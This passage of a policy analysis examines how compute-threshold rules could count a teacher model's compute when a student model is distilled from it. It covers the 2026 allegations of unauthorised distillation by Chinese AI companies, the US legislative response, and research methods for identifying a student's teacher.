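The easiest case is a teacher with open weights and published training figures, such as Llama 3.1 405B, because anyone can work out its compute. But Meta cannot tell who is distilling it, because developers can download the weights and run them on their own chips. Only the student's developer could report the distillation, and it would need to do little more than name the teacher. Developers publish training figures less often than weights, however, and these incomplete records are one reason Casper and colleagues would exempt open resources from the count.

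If a company uses a closed teacher with the owner's permission, both companies know about the distillation but only the owner knows the teacher's compute. Microsoft's use of GPT-4o for phi-4 is probably an example, given its partnership with OpenAI. A legislature could require either company to report the teacher's compute, which the student's developer could ask for in its contract with the owner.

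Permission is often informal, though. According to Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), academics commonly distil commercial models in their research, and most people accept this if the result will not compete commercially with the teacher. Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. The teacher's owner may never hear of such a project, and the researchers have no contract that entitles them to know the teacher's training compute.

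Counting the teacher's compute is even harder when the teacher is a closed model used against its owner's terms. The owner knows how much compute it used and may notice suspicious traffic, but it cannot see which answers were used to train which model. The student's developer knows which answers it used but doesn't know the teacher's compute, and reporting honestly would give the owner evidence of a breach of contract.

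Finally, a developer may train on a teacher's text without knowing it. In the expanded version of its R1 paper, DeepSeek says it trained V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Under the EU's exemption for public data, providers don't have to trace such text. Someone who compiles a public dataset from a model's answers usually knows the source and could label it.

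| Teacher | Who knows its compute | Who knows about the distillation | Who could report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights, published figures | Everyone | The student's developer | The student's developer |
| Closed, used with permission | The owner | Usually both companies | Either company |
| Closed, used against the owner's terms | The owner | The student's developer, though the owner may suspect it | The owner, from its suspicions, or the student's developer, by admitting a breach |
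| Unknown, from the web or a public dataset | The owner, if anyone can identify the teacher | Often nobody, sometimes the dataset's compiler | The compiler, for a dataset it made |

### Finding a figure for the teacher

An outsider can estimate a closed model's compute from reports about the hardware. Erben and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. They also write that leading models usually train for two to four months, and that chips typically achieve 20 to 60 percent of their peak speed. An A100 can perform at most 3.12 × 10^14 16-bit operations per second, which gives these limits:

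- Low: 25,000 chips for 60 days at 20 percent of peak speed, or about 8 × 10^24 FLOP.
- High: 25,000 chips for 120 days at 60 percent of peak speed, or about 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

The high figure is six times the low one, and the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP lies between them. A developer that trained a student on GPT-4's answers could not tell from these figures whether full inheritance put the student over the threshold. The European Commission's guidelines allow an error of only 30 percent. The uncertainty matters less for larger teachers. If the range for a newer model ran from 10^26 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP, even the lowest value would put a student over the EU's threshold.

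The compute used to answer a developer's queries is also hard to measure, because the teacher's owner runs the chips. Casper and colleagues would accept an estimate based on the market price of compute. They also recommend a separate threshold for cost, since a developer that buys answers has an exact bill for an auditor to check. The bill is a fair guide to the teacher's inference, though it includes the owner's profit margin. It is almost useless for estimating the teacher's training compute, because owners spread the cost of training over all their customers.

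**The owner could disclose the teacher's training compute.** This would be the most accurate method, but owners may regard the figure as a trade secret. Toner testified that model designs, training recipes and full datasets are commercially sensitive, but that companies could disclose test results and risk analyses without harming their competitiveness. Total compute is on neither list. It reveals less than a training recipe, but a rival that guessed the model's size from its speed and price could use the total to estimate how many tokens the owner trained on.

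A statement that the teacher took "more than 10^25 FLOP" to train would reveal much less and would be enough for status inheritance. The EU could do without even that statement, because providers of models above the threshold already report their compute to the Commission, and the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. A student's developer could look up the teacher on that list. Without such a public source, the developer would have to rely on the teacher's owner, which might be a competitor, to provide the information.

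A regulator could instead publish a **default figure for each well-known closed teacher**. This would cost small developers nothing, and every student of the same teacher would inherit the same amount. However, mistakes would be hard to correct. Regulators often set a high default so that a company will provide better evidence, but here the teacher's owner has the evidence, while the students' developers bear the consequences. The owner may be happy for its competitors' models to be assigned too much compute. Keeping the figures up to date would also take work, because owners often sell several versions of a model under one name.

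The least demanding measure is to require a student model's developer to list its teachers, with the version of each and a rough figure for how much of its text the developer used. The regulator would then find the teachers' training compute. A small developer can do this easily if it keeps records while it collects the data, and someone who fine-tunes a model on a public dataset could just name the dataset. The choice of teachers is part of a training recipe, so the list should probably go to the regulator in confidence. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that sharing sensitive information with regulators creates security risks. Toner answers such worries by saying that the companies already store this information, where spies can also reach it.

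A list of teachers combined with a regulator's table of approximate compute figures would probably work well enough for honest developers. It would do little about a developer that had taken a teacher's answers without permission and was prepared to lie.

### The 2026 dispute over unauthorised distillation

In early 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each published accounts of Chinese companies distilling their models without permission. In the most detailed, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That is about twenty times the number of samples DeepSeek used to train its six R1 students, though some of the exchanges may never have been used for training. Anthropic also described distillation as a legitimate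 method that laboratories routinely use on their own models.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) came out on the same day. The Forum, whose members include all three companies, calls distillation authorised when a company distils its own model or an open model with a permissive licence, and adversarial when someone copies a model's abilities through covert access, often in breach of the model's terms. The Forum concedes that the methods it describes all have harmless uses, which makes adversarial distillation hard to detect. The brief does not accuse any company by name or discuss how to count compute.

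Toner testified to senators on 22 April that there was strong evidence of Chinese companies distilling American models, but that public information did not show how much it helped them. She thought distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they kept up with American laboratories. She explained that it lets a developer speed up or skip parts of the work, chiefly producing training data, but cannot copy a model outright. She advised Congress against measures aimed only at distillation because they might restrict American products or draw resources away from worse threats such as cyberattacks.

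The American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI took a much stronger view in September. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named. They described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

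The agencies may have classified evidence, but the advisory does not establish that conclusion. It infers the importance of distillation from the scale of the campaigns, without measuring how much any model gained. Some of its details also need explaining. It lists GPT-5 among the teachers for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 "between late 2024 and mid-2025", but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than six months after R1. GPT-5 could have taught a later version of either model but not the original R1. Moonshot's alleged teachers include gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI releases for free.

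Journalists have since added evidence from outside the American laboratories. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) describes a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and other documents that showed increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quotes an unnamed source who partly blamed better safeguards against distillation for the delay of Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. If that is right, distillation matters a good deal to Z.AI, but one anonymous source is weak evidence.

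The accused companies have given less detail. The expanded R1 paper, which predates Anthropic's allegation, responds to the suspicion about R1 by saying that DeepSeek did not intentionally include text from OpenAI's models in the final phase of V3-Base's pre-training. This does not answer Anthropic's allegation, which concerns Claude. Z.AI did not immediately respond when asked about the delay to GLM-5.5.

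### What governments have done

Members of the House of Representatives introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) on 15 April, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the executive branch would have 180 days to identify the foreign companies responsible for such campaigns. It would publish their names and decide whether to put them on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. It could also freeze their property. The day after the vote, the White House promised in a memorandum to share information with American laboratories and explore ways to hold foreign companies accountable.

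Penalties have been slow to follow. In June, Collins (2026) reported in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* that the White House had held off on blacklisting DeepSeek to avoid raising tensions with China. A month later, a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, according to *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (CyberScoop, 2026). By mid-October, the government had still not put any Chinese developer of open models on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*.

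In October, lawmakers from both parties proposed a second bill, which would have the federal standards agency NIST help develop guidance on distillation attacks (CyberScoop, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026). The April bill had not become law by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it.

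The most forceful recent measure is a Commerce Department licence requirement, in force since 19 November, meant to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The rule restricts the compute available for training a student model, whatever data the developer uses.

### Whether a compute rule could reach these students

The teacher-inference rule would add little to the compute counted for a model distilled without authorisation. Suppose one company had collected all 16 million exchanges that Anthropic described, each with 5,000 tokens, from a teacher that used a trillion parameters per token. The teacher's inference would come to 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 2 percent of the EU's higher threshold.

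Full inheritance could put such a student over the threshold, since the best American models were probably trained with far more than 10^25 FLOP. But the regulator would have to prove that the distillation took place, and most of the evidence would be on servers in China. The AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, so the Commission could demand an answer from the company, but it would have trouble checking that answer.

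Inheritance may not matter for the flagship models at the centre of the dispute. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, according to The Business Times. If it uses only 2 percent of them for each token and is trained on 30 trillion tokens, its own training takes 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which would exceed the EU's threshold under every counting rule. Inheritance would matter for the smaller models that the same companies release, and for models that outsiders distil from them.

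The main defences against unauthorised distillation are currently contracts and technical safeguards. The American laboratories ban it in their terms of service and try to detect and block the accounts responsible. They also share some information about suspicious activity, although Toner said their lawyers limit this for fear of breaking antitrust law. Distillation is not illegal in itself. Toner thought that recreating a competitor's training data might count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means, but the Center for Data Innovation (2026) doubts that existing laws on trade secrets and computer fraud can stop large campaigns backed by a state. *AI Distillation Attacks*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, identifies the Entity List and a 2022 law on intellectual property theft as tools the government could use now.

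None of these measures replaces a safety rule, because they depend on whether the student's developer had permission. If Anthropic sold a company the right to distil Claude, the contract and trade problems would disappear, but the student would be just as capable. Making a harmless student from stolen answers would still break the terms of service. Trade restrictions also don't make a developer test its student before release or protect it against misuse.

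### Identifying a teacher from its student

If a developer won't name the teacher model, an investigator may be able to identify it from the student's behaviour. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, trained small GPT-2 students on text from five open models and tried to match each student to its teacher. Comparing the wording of their outputs was little better than guessing. A classifier based on grammatical habits, measured as common sequences of four parts of speech, was right 51 to 71 percent of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20 percent by chance.

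Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, did much better by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself. Their method collects text from each candidate teacher and calculates a score:

score = earlier version's loss on the text − student's loss on the text

The score is high when training has made the candidate's text more probable. Some teachers produce more predictable text than others, so the student's loss alone would make them look like the source every time. Subtracting it from the earlier version's loss corrects for this.

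The researchers distilled three teachers into four base models using two sets of prompts, and kept the 19 students that had improved. They then used the method to identify each student's teacher from four candidates, one of which had taught none of the students. It was right almost every time. Using the student's loss alone, without the earlier version, was right for 29 percent of the Llama teacher's students and none of the other two teachers' students. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

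These conditions are favourable because each student had a single teacher and learned from it in the last stage of training, whereas DeepSeek's R1 students probably had several teachers between them and their base models. The investigator also needs the student's token probabilities, which are unavailable for many closed models, and an earlier version of the student that the teacher has not influenced. Because the true teacher may not be among the candidates, Rawat and colleagues added a stricter test that must give the same answer on two sets of prompts. R1 was the best match for Alibaba's QwQ-32B, but they present this only as evidence of possible distillation, since many current models have learned from one another. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has an interest in such methods.

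The teacher's owner can make detection easier by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the model's choice of words that students pick up. *TextSeal* (2026) reports a case in which the odds of seeing such a strong signal by chance were below 1 in 10^109, with no significant loss in what the students learned. *Watermark Basins* (2026) tests detection through an API alone and finds that it weakens if the developer rewrites the teacher's text first or trains the student further, or if the investigator asks about unrelated subjects.

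The test in *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) also wrongly flagged students of an unmarked teacher, slightly more often than the intended 1 percent. Even at 1 percent, a regulator that screened a thousand models that weren't distilled from a marked teacher would falsely accuse the developers of about ten of them.

*A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026) describes a procedure closer to what a court would need. The teacher's owner gives an independent auditor its logs of the suspect's queries and the teacher's answers, and the auditor tests whether the suspect's model has learned those particular answers. The test produces a p-value, the probability of a match at least this strong if the model had never been trained on the teacher's answers. A judge should not read this as the probability that the developer is innocent, which also depends on the other evidence.

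Such tests could already justify an investigation, and could support a case that also had account records, payments or a witness, but they are too weak to prove a case alone. American federal courts consider a method's known error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence, and nobody has measured the error rates of these tests on commercial models with several unknown teachers. A positive result also doesn't show how the teacher's text reached the student. A model fine-tuned on the public OpenThoughts dataset would show traces of R1 even if its developer had never queried R1. Even a perfect match would only identify the teacher, not how much compute was used to train it.

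### Whether the student's developer should carry the duty

A developer might reasonably object to duties based on computation it neither paid for nor controlled. The s1 team trained its model on 1,000 answers from Gemini, and under full inheritance its legal position would depend on decisions Google made about Gemini before the project began.

Ownership of the compute does not settle the matter by itself. A company that stores a dangerous chemical has to store it safely even if another company made it, because the duty follows from the danger. Compute thresholds already count a base model's pre-training toward models fine-tuned from it, even though a company that fine-tunes Llama did not pay for Meta's pre-training. The ownership objection has more force for distillation because the teacher's compute is such weak evidence of what the student can do. A developer has little ground for complaint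 if its student really is dangerous, but it has good ground if the only evidence of danger is the amount of compute another company used.

Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, raises a different complaint about fairness. In Klaassen's account, Washington calls it fair use when American laboratories train on the world's writing, but a malicious attack when Chinese laboratories train on the American models' outputs. This is a serious argument about who owns the text, but it has little bearing on safety duties, which ought to be the same for a student model whether its developer bought the teacher's outputs, took them or found them on the web.

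What a law can fairly require of a developer depends on what the developer knew. A developer that chose a teacher can name it and test the student for the abilities it set out to copy. One that unknowingly collected a teacher's text from the web can do neither, although it can still test its model's general abilities. The burden of compliance should also bear some relation to the size of the project. Listing Gemini as a teacher would have taken the s1 team a few minutes, whereas complying with the EU's full systemic-risk duties could have cost far more than the training.
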